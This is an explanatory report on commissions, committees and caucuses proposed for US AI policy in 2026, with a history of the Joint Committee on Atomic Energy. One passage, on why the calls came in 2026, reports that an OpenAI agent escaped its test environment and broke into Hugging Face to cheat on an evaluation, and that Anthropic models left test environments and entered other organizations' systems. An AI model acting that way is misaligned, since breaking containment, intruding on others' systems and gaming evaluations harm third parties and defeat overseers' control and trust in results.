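# Bipartisan commissions, forums and accords on AI policy in the United States: what they have produced and how to design the next one

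## Kinds of advisory body and how a recommendation becomes law

Congress and presidents often appoint temporary groups to advise them on hard policy questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) counts 174 commissions that Congress has created by statute since 1989, on subjects from terrorism to the preservation of jazz. Presidents also appoint panels, party leaders in the House and Senate set up task forces of legislators, and the White House sometimes negotiates voluntary promises with companies. Washington has already tried several of these approaches on artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026, senators, House members and policy researchers called for a new bipartisan national body to work out federal AI policy.

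Models for an AI commission include the 9/11 Commission and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had very different powers. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the terrorist attacks of September 2001, could demand documents and testimony but could only advise. The Joint Committee, which oversaw nuclear policy for Congress from 1946 to 1977, consisted of sitting legislators and could send bills to the floor. A body's title is a poor guide to its powers, because no law defines "congressional commission" and some commissions are called boards, panels or task forces.

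### What each body can do

The two most important powers are issuing subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, and reporting bills, which means sending them from a committee to the full House or Senate for a possible vote.

| Body | Who creates it | Who sits on it | Can it compel evidence? | Can it send a bill to the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory commission | Congress, by law | Mostly outside experts and former officials, sometimes sitting legislators | Rarely | No |
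| Presidential commission | The president | People the president chooses | Only if Congress grants the power | No |
| Working group or task force | Party leaders in Congress | Sitting legislators | No | No |
| Caucus | Its own members | Sitting legislators | No | No |
| Select committee | One chamber or both, by resolution | Sitting legislators | If its resolution or the chamber's rules allow | Sometimes |
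| Joint committee | Both chambers | Members of the House and the Senate | Depends on its founding text | Rarely |
| Standing committee | Each chamber, in its rules | Sitting legislators | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary accord | The government and companies | Nobody; companies sign it | No | No |

A statutory commission reports to Congress and usually the president, while a presidential commission typically reports only to the president or the head of an agency. The Congressional Research Service notes that when a report goes to only one of these recipients, the others are less likely to act on it.

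Congress rarely gives commissions subpoena power. *Designing Congressional Commissions* (Straus 2022) found that only 12 of 168 had it. Those 12 include the 9/11 Commission and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018 to study the country's defense against cyberattacks. They do not include the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the same statute created. One worry is that commissioners never face voters and so have less reason to use the power carefully. Congress has sometimes granted a limited version. A commission on gambling could subpoena documents but not witnesses, and the commission on the 2008 financial crisis needed the agreement of at least one minority-party appointee to issue a subpoena. Without subpoena power, a commission has little recourse when an agency or company refuses a request. This is a handicap for a commission on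 AI because companies hold much of the evidence about their own models.

Congressional committees can use subpoenas when negotiation fails, as Garvey (2021) explained in testimony to the House. Standing committees, the permanent panels that handle most legislation, can also report bills to the full chamber. A select committee has whatever powers its founding resolution gives it, and some can only investigate. The four current permanent joint committees conduct studies or handle administrative tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025), but a temporary joint committee on the federal deficit, which Congress set up in 2011, could consider legislative proposals.

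The Congressional Research Service (2019) counted 854 working groups, task forces and caucuses in the Congress of 2017–2018. These groups have no formal powers, but the members of a task force are legislators, so they can introduce bills themselves and lobby the colleagues who chair committees.

### From a report to a statute

If a commission recommends that a federal office test frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) before companies release them, Congress usually has no duty to act on the recommendation, or even to reply.

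The advice then has to be written as a bill. A few commissions do this themselves because their founding laws require it. For example, one that studied a national women's history museum had to submit a legislative plan to seven named committees. Otherwise, a legislator's staff and the nonpartisan attorneys of each chamber's Legislative Counsel draft the bill. It also needs a sponsor, because only a member of the House or Senate can introduce it.

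The next steps, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) sets out, run as follows.

1. **Committee.** The House refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, and the Senate usually picks one. A bill on AI testing could touch commerce, science and defense, so several House committees might each get a piece. The chair decides which bills receive any attention. If the chair takes this one up, the committee may hold a hearing, then meets to vote on amendments (a "markup"), and a majority can report the bill.
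2. **Floor.** In the House, majority-party leaders decide what comes up. They can use a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires a two-thirds vote, or they can have the Rules Committee write terms under which a simple majority is enough. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, unless every senator consents to a quicker arrangement.
3. **The other chamber.** Both chambers must pass identical text. They either trade amendments or appoint a conference committee of members from each side to write a compromise.
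4. **Signature.** The president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and Congress rarely manages it.

Most bills stop in committee. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman 2024) traced bills through the three Congresses from 2017 to 2023. In each one, more than 700 bills passed by the House reached the Senate. Between 56 and 61 percent of them died there without any action, not even a hearing. Another 28 percent became law on their own. Only 2 to 5 percent got through a Senate committee and then died on the floor.

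The 60-vote threshold is probably part of why some bills stalled in committee, because a chair has little reason to spend time on a bill that cannot reach 60 votes. The bills counted here covered every subject and had already passed one chamber. A commission's recommendation starts much earlier in the process, so measuring how often such recommendations succeed requires a different kind of study.

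A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it. When that Congress ends, every unpassed bill lapses, and to continue, a sponsor must reintroduce it and start over in committee. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027.

Commissions fit this calendar badly. Straus estimates that appointing members, hiring staff and finding offices can take six months or more, and deadlines for final reports have ranged from under six months to over three years. So a commission that one Congress creates will often report to the next, whose committee chairs may not have asked for its advice.

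Congress can get around these obstacles by writing "fast track" procedures into the statute that creates a commission. These procedures set strict deadlines for committees considering a bill that carries out the recommendations, and they allow a simple majority of the Senate to bring the bill to a final vote. Their best-known use is for closing military bases.

### Why so much AI law is in the defense bill

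A recommendation can also become law as part of a larger bill. Volden and Wiseman found that the number of Senate bills that advanced past the committee stage and then became law inside larger packages rose from 36 in the 2017–2018 Congress to 102 in the 2021–2022 Congress.

For AI, the package is nearly always the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Congress treats it as must-pass, so leaders have to find floor time for it and negotiators have to agree on a common text. Senate rules generally allow amendments on unrelated subjects. A provision in the bill avoids the points where a separate bill would most likely stall. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, writes that most successful federal AI lawmaking since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 has come through the NDAA.

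The 1,259-page defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025. It bars the Defense Department from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). It orders a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, and security standards that will bind contractors. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its own policy on autonomous weapons. The act also creates a committee of senior defense officials to plan for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and restricts American investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors.

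Published counts of these provisions differ because they cover different things. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) sets out to compile the major AI-related provisions, concentrates on the Defense Department, and counts "nearly two dozen". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counts 37 AI-related sections across the whole act, including parts that govern the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the Treasury.

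The defense bill has limits as a place to make AI policy because most of its AI provisions concern how the government itself buys, tests and uses the technology. Neither Kraus nor Basumallik and colleagues describe any rule about what a company must do before it releases a model to the public. Legislators have tried to use the bill for broader purposes, with mixed results. One such purpose is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In November 2025 Republicans were seeking support for language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but negotiators dropped preemption from the defense bill shortly before it passed. In 2026 senators sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the next defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

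The defense bill is "must pass" only by congressional habit, and that habit is under some strain. The House approved the fiscal 2027 version in July 2026 by only 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-November, Democrats were still pushing to remove a measure on technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

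Congress also uses the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) to create commissions. The NDAA passed in 2018 created commissions on AI and cyberspace, and the one passed in 2021 created a commission on emerging biotechnology.

### After the signature

A provision is enacted once both chambers have passed it and it has become law. Two things can still go wrong.

The first is money. An authorization creates or continues a program and often names a sum that Congress may later provide. An appropriation is the separate law that lets an agency spend. The investment restrictions in the fiscal 2026 NDAA came with an authorization of $150 million a year for two years, but the Treasury cannot spend any of that without an appropriation. Unlike the NDAA, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft for fiscal 2027, consists largely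 of exact amounts, such as $56,052,343,000 for Army personnel. Appropriations bills also run late. The military spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly extends earlier funding. That had never happened before, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

Once enacted, a provision still has to be implemented, meaning that Congress or an agency puts it into practice. Implementation can lag well behind enactment, as the Pentagon's planning committee on artificial general intelligence shows. The statute required the department to establish the committee by April 1, 2026, to have it meet at least every three months, and to send Congress a report by January 31, 2027, but provided no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that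 the committee existed, though the Pentagon has no duty to announce it and the committee may have been meeting quietly.

An agency can also comply with the wording of a provision without serving its purpose. Kraus notes that Congress asked for an AI assessment framework with security requirements and ethical principles, while the Pentagon treats moving too slowly as the greater danger in its AI strategy. He suspects the finished framework will emphasize safety less than the statute implies.

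An agency can also act before Congress does. The Treasury was already restricting some investment in Chinese AI under a 2023 executive order when Congress wrote similar rules into the NDAA. A recommendation that an agency can carry out under its existing authority may never need a bill.

### The case for and against commissions

The Congressional Research Service lists the standard arguments about commissions without taking a side. A commission can assemble expertise that legislators and their staffs lack, and can work on one problem full time. It can take up a subject that several committees share, such as AI. Its bipartisan membership may make its findings more credible, and its members can negotiate in private and recommend unpopular measures, since most of them never run for office. Well-known commissioners also attract press attention that a committee hearing would not.

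The remaining argument concerns collective action, as in the case of base closures. Nearly every legislator could agree that the country had too many military bases but would fight to keep the one at home. Five times, Congress had a commission draw up the list of closures and bound itself to consider the list under fast-track procedures. This worked when members shared the goal and disagreed about which bases to close. It is less clear that it would work for AI, where they also disagree about the goal.

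Critics answer that commissions let legislators avoid responsibility. A member of Congress can take credit for addressing a controversial subject without taking a position on it, and can blame the commission if its recommendations are unpopular. Critics also call commissions undemocratic, because their appointed members don't answer to voters, may not reflect the range of public opinion and can meet in private. Supporters see this freedom from elections as an advantage. How much it should count depends on whether the commission only advises or Congress has restricted its own choices in advance, as it did with the military bases.

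The last complaint is that commissions cost too much for what they deliver. Their budgets have ranged from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million, which is very little beside a $1.15 trillion defense bill. The complaint therefore depends on how often Congress ignores their advice, which researchers can count.

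## The commissions and committees proposed for AI in 2026

In June 2023 Representatives Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo, both California Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, introduced the National AI Commission Act. It would have created a 20-member commission, with each party choosing half, to recommend how the federal government should regulate AI. The bill never left committee and expired with that Congress in January 2025. Several new proposals followed in 2026, ranging from a commission on jobs to a congressional committee that could write AI law.

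### Why the calls came in 2026

The first proposal followed a dispute over military AI. In early March the Pentagon labeled Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk because it would not remove certain guardrails for military use. Anthropic sued. Two senators announced their commission bill days later (Rundle, 2026, *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban*). The government and Anthropic clashed again in June, when officials ordered the company to cut off access to a newly released model on national security grounds. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor, wrote in the Washington Examiner that the country had no neutral way to settle such a dispute (*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, 2026).

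In July, an experimental OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its test environment. It broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. That summer, Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which its models had left test environments and entered other organizations' systems.

Zoë Baird wrote in October, in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), that the heads of the major AI developers wanted a slowdown and government regulation, which industries rarely request. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would accept a verifiable pause on advanced AI if it was truly global and included China, though he thought that unlikely. The same article cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans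 wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

Senators from both parties were meanwhile negotiating an AI safety bill. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that they differed over how far it should go. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the senators would introduce a bill before the election.

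Democrats won that election and take over both chambers in January 2027. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote that they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so an AI bill would need Republican votes there. The White House opposes regulating AI, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

Finding those votes will be harder because both parties are divided over AI. *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) describes two possible coalitions. One would join progressive Democrats with populist Republicans who want to curb the big technology companies and slow AI down. The other would join pragmatists from both parties who want faster adoption and American leadership. A commission could draw all its Democrats and Republicans from either camp, so party balance alone is a poor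 guide to its recommendations.

### Proposals for a commission

Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the Economy of the Future Commission Act on March 11. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced a matching House bill in April (MeriTalk, 2026). The commission would develop "consensus legislative recommendations" on the economic changes that AI brings.

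The U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026) would create a commission with ten voting members. The Senate majority leader and the House speaker would appoint three each, and the two minority leaders two each. Each leader would have to pick one sitting legislator from his or her own chamber and fill the remaining places with outside experts in AI, education, retraining or taxation, for a total of four legislators and six outside experts. The deputy secretaries of Education, Labor, Commerce and the Treasury would be nonvoting members. No leader could appoint anyone with a personal or financial interest in the commission's duties, which would probably rule out employees of AI companies.

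The four leaders would jointly choose a Democrat and a Republican as co-chairs, one from each chamber. Few commissions have had subpoena power. Here, both co-chairs would have to sign any subpoena, so neither party could issue one alone.

The minority party has less protection when the commission votes, because a decision needs only a majority of the members present and voting. When one party controls both chambers, as Democrats will from January, its leaders appoint six of the ten voting members, enough to approve a report by themselves. A quorum for business is seven, so those six would need someone else present, but the bill doesn't make clear whether a nonvoting deputy secretary would count. The bill describes the recommendations as "consensus" recommendations, but its voting rules don't guarantee consensus.

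The commission would have to submit two reports. The first, due seven months after enactment, must estimate how AI will change employment over five and ten years in each of the roughly 1,000 industries in the most detailed federal classification. It must also forecast federal revenue. The second, due at 13 months, must recommend legislation on AI education, retraining, unemployment insurance, taxation and competitiveness.

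Both deadlines run from enactment, not from the first meeting. The bill allows 45 days for appointments and 60 days before the commission first meets. If setup took the six months that Straus warns of, the commission would have about a month left for the interim report.

The bill provides $5.25 million directly, so the commission would not have to wait for a separate spending law. Four cabinet secretaries must send Congress their assessments of the final report within 60 days. The bill does not require Congress to respond, and it contains no fast-track procedure for the recommendations. The commission would close 120 days after its final report.

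The bill is narrower than its sponsors' remarks suggested. Rundle reported that on the day of the announcement, Warner spoke of "fundamental, in certain cases almost existential questions" and Rounds raised autonomous weapons. The bill covers jobs, schools, research funding, energy and robotics, but excludes Defense Department robotics. The word "safety" appears twice in its list of duties, once in "social safety net" and once in connection with autonomous vehicles. Nothing on the list concerns testing frontier models or keeping them under control.

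The Senate sent its version to committee. Both bills will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes one of them first. If a new version became law in March 2027, the final report would arrive in April 2028, during a presidential campaign.

Baird wants a commission on the risks that the Warner–Rounds bill leaves out. She is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and advised the secretary of commerce on technology in the Biden administration. Her commission would mix leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security with former officials, public interest groups, independent experts and companies, including AI developers. It would make an initial report within six months and answer four questions:

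1. What should the federal government's role be, what capacity must it build, and what emergency action can it take in the meantime?
2. What are the responsibilities of those who develop and deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
3. How should developers, government agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including agreements with China?

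She argues that Congress should immediately require government safety review and independent reviewers embedded in the companies, and use the commission to frame the wider regulation. She cites as precedents commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the September 11 attacks.

Baird leaves open who would appoint the members, whether they could issue subpoenas and who would pay. Her timetable is also tight. She wants the new Congress ready to act by spring, and the six months after her article's publication end in late April. Even if Congress had created the commission the day the article was published, ordinary delays in hiring and appointments could have used up all six months.

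### Proposals for a new committee

A commission has to persuade a congressional committee to take up its advice. Several Democrats would rather create a new committee.

On September 29, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Hickenlooper took up the idea in a November 19 letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the new Senate majority (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked for a committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology, and said it could "complement the work of our other relevant committees." He did not specify whether the committee could report bills.

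In the letter, Hickenlooper also calls for outside evaluation of AI models, protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He would consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance their own capabilities without human control. His reasons for a committee were partly electoral, since he hoped it would help establish Democrats as "the party Americans trust." That argument is natural among party colleagues, but it gives Republicans little reason to join.

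The Senate can create a select committee without approval from the House or the president, but the committee's bills would still have to go through House committees.

A joint committee would address part of that problem by including members of both chambers. The Center for American Progress argues for a temporary one in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. It is concerned about automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and considers the threat urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Baird, a fellow at the think tank, recommended a different kind of body within weeks of that proposal.

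Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has made the most ambitious proposal. In December Slotkin (2026) called for a bipartisan joint committee "with full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry," citing the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as the model. No committee can pass a law by itself, but one with the powers of the Atomic Energy committee could send bills to the floor of both chambers.

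Slotkin combined the proposal with a demand for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centers and selling powerful chips to China. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, also quotes her as saying that Republicans "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing." Her committee would still need Republican cooperation to be bipartisan in practice.

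### Groups that have already formed

Representatives George Whitesides (D-California), Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19, which required no one else's permission. They cited the July breach of Hugging Face and the Anthropic incidents as their reasons, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

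The caucus plans to draft safety bills and endorse existing ones. After a serious incident, it will bring together developers, experts and officials to brief members of Congress. It will also connect congressional offices with outside experts, campaign publicly for AI safety, and give a voice to members who do not sit on the committees that handle AI.

The AI safety caucus leans Democratic. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among its 26 founding members and called even that number notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Lieu, Obernolte and Jacobs joined. The caucus gives the sponsors of several AI bills a place to seek each other's votes.

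The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, had already run a private AI commission from October 2025 to June 2026. Its honorary co-chairs were Hickenlooper, Obernolte, Senator Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Representative Suzan DelBene (D-Washington). The working co-chairs came from the consulting firm Accenture Federal Services and the Paladin Institute. Of the 19 other commissioners, 13 worked for technology companies, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic.

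The resulting report, the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), covers innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy and alliances. On governance, the commission recommended a lasting federal framework that sorts AI systems by risk and includes rules on data, transparency and incident reporting. It wanted the government to start with a national scorecard of American competitiveness in AI and a new approach to international partnerships. By November, Hickenlooper, one of the honorary co-chairs, had moved far enough from his summer position to ask his party to consider banning a whole line of AI development.

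### How the proposals compare

| Body and proposer | Members | Powers | Mandate | Timetable | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy of the Future Commission (Warner, Rounds, Obernolte, Jacobs) | 4 legislators, 6 outside experts, 4 nonvoting officials | Advice; subpoenas under the co-chairs' signatures | Economic effects of AI | Reports 7 and 13 months after enactment | Prepare workers and keep the US competitive |
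| Public-private commission (Baird) | Legislators, former officials, companies, public interest groups, experts | Advice | Government's role in AI risk | First report within 6 months | Reduce catastrophic risk and keep the US lead |
| Senate select committee (Luján; Hickenlooper) | Senators | Would depend on its resolution | AI policy across committees | No deadline in Hickenlooper's letter | Help the Senate keep pace with AI |
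| Joint select committee (Center for American Progress) | Members of both chambers | Would depend on its founding text | Automated AI research | Stresses urgency | Address a threat to the world |
| Joint Committee on AI (Slotkin) | Members of both chambers | Legislation and oversight | AI safety and the AI industry | Ongoing | Put guardrails around AI |
| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (Whitesides, Moran, Beyer) | House members | None | Safety bills and incident briefings | Began November 2026 | Reduce serious risks while supporting innovation |
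| Atlantic Council commission | Mostly company executives, with 4 legislators as honorary co-chairs | None | Overall US strategy on AI | Reported June 2026 | Sustain US leadership |

Almost every proposer says safety and progress are compatible, but they mean different things by this. The protection in the Warner–Rounds bill is economic. In FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*, Warner spoke of supporting people whose jobs AI disrupts and ensuring that the country "leads the world in the industries of the future." Rounds said the commission would help "keep America ahead of our global competitors."

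The Atlantic Council commission valued safeguards largely because they build public trust, which it called "a prerequisite for the United States to compete effectively." Whitesides put safety first and called "safe, secure, and controllable AI" the "only path to unlocking its full promise." His Republican co-chair, Nathaniel Moran, said, "We don't have to choose between innovation and safety." Beyer said more bluntly that progress "can't come at the expense of our national security or public safety."

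Baird asked how the government could "protect the AI future while maintaining America's lead in AI development." Hickenlooper wrote that AI could "help us solve our greatest challenges" but that people should be "deeply worried about what AI means for our future." *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reports an interview in which he favored racing China while regulating frontier models the way nuclear weapons and airplanes are regulated. Slotkin compared AI to nuclear power, which she said the country had managed by "putting left and right limits around it."

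Most of these statements would not help a commissioner decide what to do when a safeguard does slow a company down. Slotkin's pause and Hickenlooper's possible ban are clearer, because both would stop some development.

### Objections

Critics can reasonably ask why AI needs another body when standing committees already have the powers to deal with it. The best answer is that too many committees share the subject. The Warner–Rounds bill would send its commission's final report to 12 committees, six in each chamber. But a new select committee would only add one more unless the others gave up some of their authority, and Hickenlooper promised that it would complement them rather than replace them.

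In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) argues that Congress mainly lacks technical staff. He wants it to rebuild the in-house expertise it had in the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that closed in 1995 under Speaker Newt Gingrich. That expertise would help the existing committees, including when they judge a commission's recommendations. But a new agency would take time to build and would not settle the disagreements that stalled the Senate talks.

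Other legislators think Congress should simply pass a bill. In September Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on a bill they had written (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Beyer and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until AI safeguards passed (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

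The speed of AI development strengthens their case. The Atlantic Council commission estimated that the leading laboratories released about 18 frontier models during its eight months of work. At that rate, they would release about 29 more before the Warner–Rounds commission finished its final report. However, the Senate talks stalled because senators disagreed about how far to go, and demanding a faster vote would not resolve that disagreement. Some proposers want both. Baird would impose a few requirements at once and study the rest, and Beyer asked for immediate legislation two months before he helped found the caucus.

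Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, doubts that Congress can regulate AI at all. After Amodei said he would push for strong guardrails in the coming months, Massie responded that technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund politicians through political action committees. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote in a post quoted by Newsweek.

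He was criticizing Congress in general, but his criticism applies to several of these proposals. Company employees dominated the Atlantic Council commission, and Baird would give AI developers seats on hers. Google, IBM and the software company Workday support the Warner–Rounds bill. That bill's conflict-of-interest rule would keep many industry candidates off the commission, and the commission could subpoena company records without giving companies a vote. Companies could still lobby the legislators who later decide what to do with the report. Massie's solution is a president and cabinet willing to break the pattern, but the current White House opposes regulating AI.

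## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946 to 1977

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Slotkin wants to copy for AI, was the only permanent joint committee in modern times with the power to report bills. Congress created it a year after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima to oversee a technology the government owned almost completely.

### How Congress set it up

In October 1945 the Truman administration backed a bill, drafted by the War Department, that would have put atomic energy largely under military control. The White House then noticed that the bill would limit the president's power to remove the officials in charge, and Truman privately withdrew his support. A special Senate committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Connecticut Democrat, wrote the alternative that Truman signed on August 1, 1946. *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service study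 of the joint committee, covers this history in detail.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The AEC was a permanent executive agency run by five full-time commissioners, unlike the temporary advisory commissions that Congress sets up today. It made the weapons, owned the plants and paid for the research. The Joint Committee oversaw the AEC for Congress.

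The joint committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five seats from either chamber. A motion needed a majority of all 18 members, but not a separate majority of each chamber's members. The larger party could therefore hold ten seats, exactly enough to win a vote by itself.

Both chambers had to refer to the committee every bill that mainly concerned the AEC or the "development, use, or control of atomic energy." The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed." The committee could also issue subpoenas, hire its own experts and borrow staff from federal agencies.

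Congress seems to have given this design little thought. The Senate debated patents and commercial uses but hardly mentioned the joint committee, and the House ignored it in debate. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, whose 1961 study of the committee preceded their book *Government of the Atom* (1963), found no sign that Congress had settled how the committee would report bills or which chamber would supply the chair. They suspected that the drafters were thinking of a wartime arrangement in which four committee chairmen quietly approved money for the atomic bomb and hid it in other agencies' budgets.

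The committee was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began pressing the AEC to expand its programs. It had the staff to do so, with about 20 employees at a time when the law limited most committees to four professional and six clerical staff. A seat on it did not count against a senator's other assignments, so senior legislators joined and tended to stay.

### How it made law

The joint committee took the place of separate House and Senate committees. It held one set of hearings and sent identical bills to both chambers. If the chambers still disagreed, members of the joint committee formed the conference committee that settled the differences. Only four of the AEC's annual authorization bills between 1958 and 1977 needed a conference.

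The drawback, as Green and Rosenthal pointed out, was that Congress had fewer ideas to choose from, because the House and Senate each received the same finished product.

The committee's most important law opened nuclear power to private companies. The committee held public hearings in 1953, where company representatives complained that secrecy rules were holding them back. Officials also feared that the Soviet Union would win what one AEC commissioner called a "nuclear power race" (Walker and Wellock, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, 2010). The committee's chair, Representative Sterling Cole, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on June 30, 1954, and President Eisenhower signed it two months later.

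The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* ended the government's monopoly on technical data and let companies own reactors under licenses from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), although the government still owned the nuclear fuel. The act required the AEC to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful uses of atomic energy while protecting public health and safety. The AEC now had to build weapons and both promote and regulate the nuclear industry. Walker and Wellock, historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over regulation, conclude that these duties were incompatible in a single agency.

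The 1954 act also strengthened the committee. The Defense Department now had to keep it informed about atomic matters, and every other agency had to answer its questions about them. The AEC needed the committee's authorization for new construction and, after a 1963 amendment, for its entire budget. Some decisions, including certain contracts and agreements with foreign governments, had to be submitted to the committee at least 30 days before they took effect. The committee could object during that time, and the AEC often gave way without a formal veto.

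The new law did not persuade many utilities to build reactors, partly because they feared an accident. A General Electric executive told the committee in 1954 that accidents were possible "no matter how careful anyone in the atomic energy business may try to be." Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC that a worst-case accident could cause $7 billion in property damage.

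Two committee members, Representative Melvin Price of Illinois and Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, sponsored the solution, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It required operators of large reactors to buy all the private insurance they could get. The government would pay up to $500 million more, and the law capped total liability for one accident at the combined amount, $560 million. That would have covered about 8 percent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case, unless Congress voted more money.

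In return, the public got more access to safety reviews. The act gave the AEC's outside panel of reactor safety experts a permanent legal basis. It also required the AEC to publish the panel's reports on proposed reactors and to hold hearings on the reactors' licenses. Anderson wanted these provisions because of a dispute over a reactor in Michigan.

### Promoter and overseer

That dispute began in January 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes, on Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC granted a construction permit despite its safety panel's reservations. The joint committee objected loudly, which is evidence against the view that it cared only about promoting nuclear power. Ten years later, some of the reactor's fuel partly melted, though nobody was hurt.

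In the same year, however, the committee pressed the AEC to move faster. Two of its Democrats, Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, introduced a bill directing the AEC to build six pilot power plants, each of a different design, at "the maximum possible rate." Congress narrowly rejected it, but Walker and Wellock write that the committee's impatience put great pressure on the AEC to show results.

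The committee also used its influence over appointments. Admiral Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC from 1953 to 1958, angered the committee by withholding information that he considered confidential advice to the president. Its senators approved his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency. McCone then sided with the committee on AEC programs even when that meant opposing the president's budget policies.

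By the 1970s some members were uneasy about these relationships. Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat who joined in 1971, was disturbed by Admiral Hyman Rickover's influence within the committee on behalf of his nuclear ships and submarines. In 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, the new head of the AEC, reorganized its staff without the committee's approval, which her predecessors had needed. She took safety research away from the division that developed reactors. Some members resented not being consulted, while others admired her.

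The committee's own account of its work also supports the critics. In a handbook, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) listed programs it had "expedited and supported," including the hydrogen bomb, nuclear-powered ships, food irradiation and the breeder reactor. It described its "watchdog" role as making sure the atomic program made adequate progress and spent public money well. It did not mention safety in that description, although it had a subcommittee on licensing and regulation and another that dealt partly with radiation.

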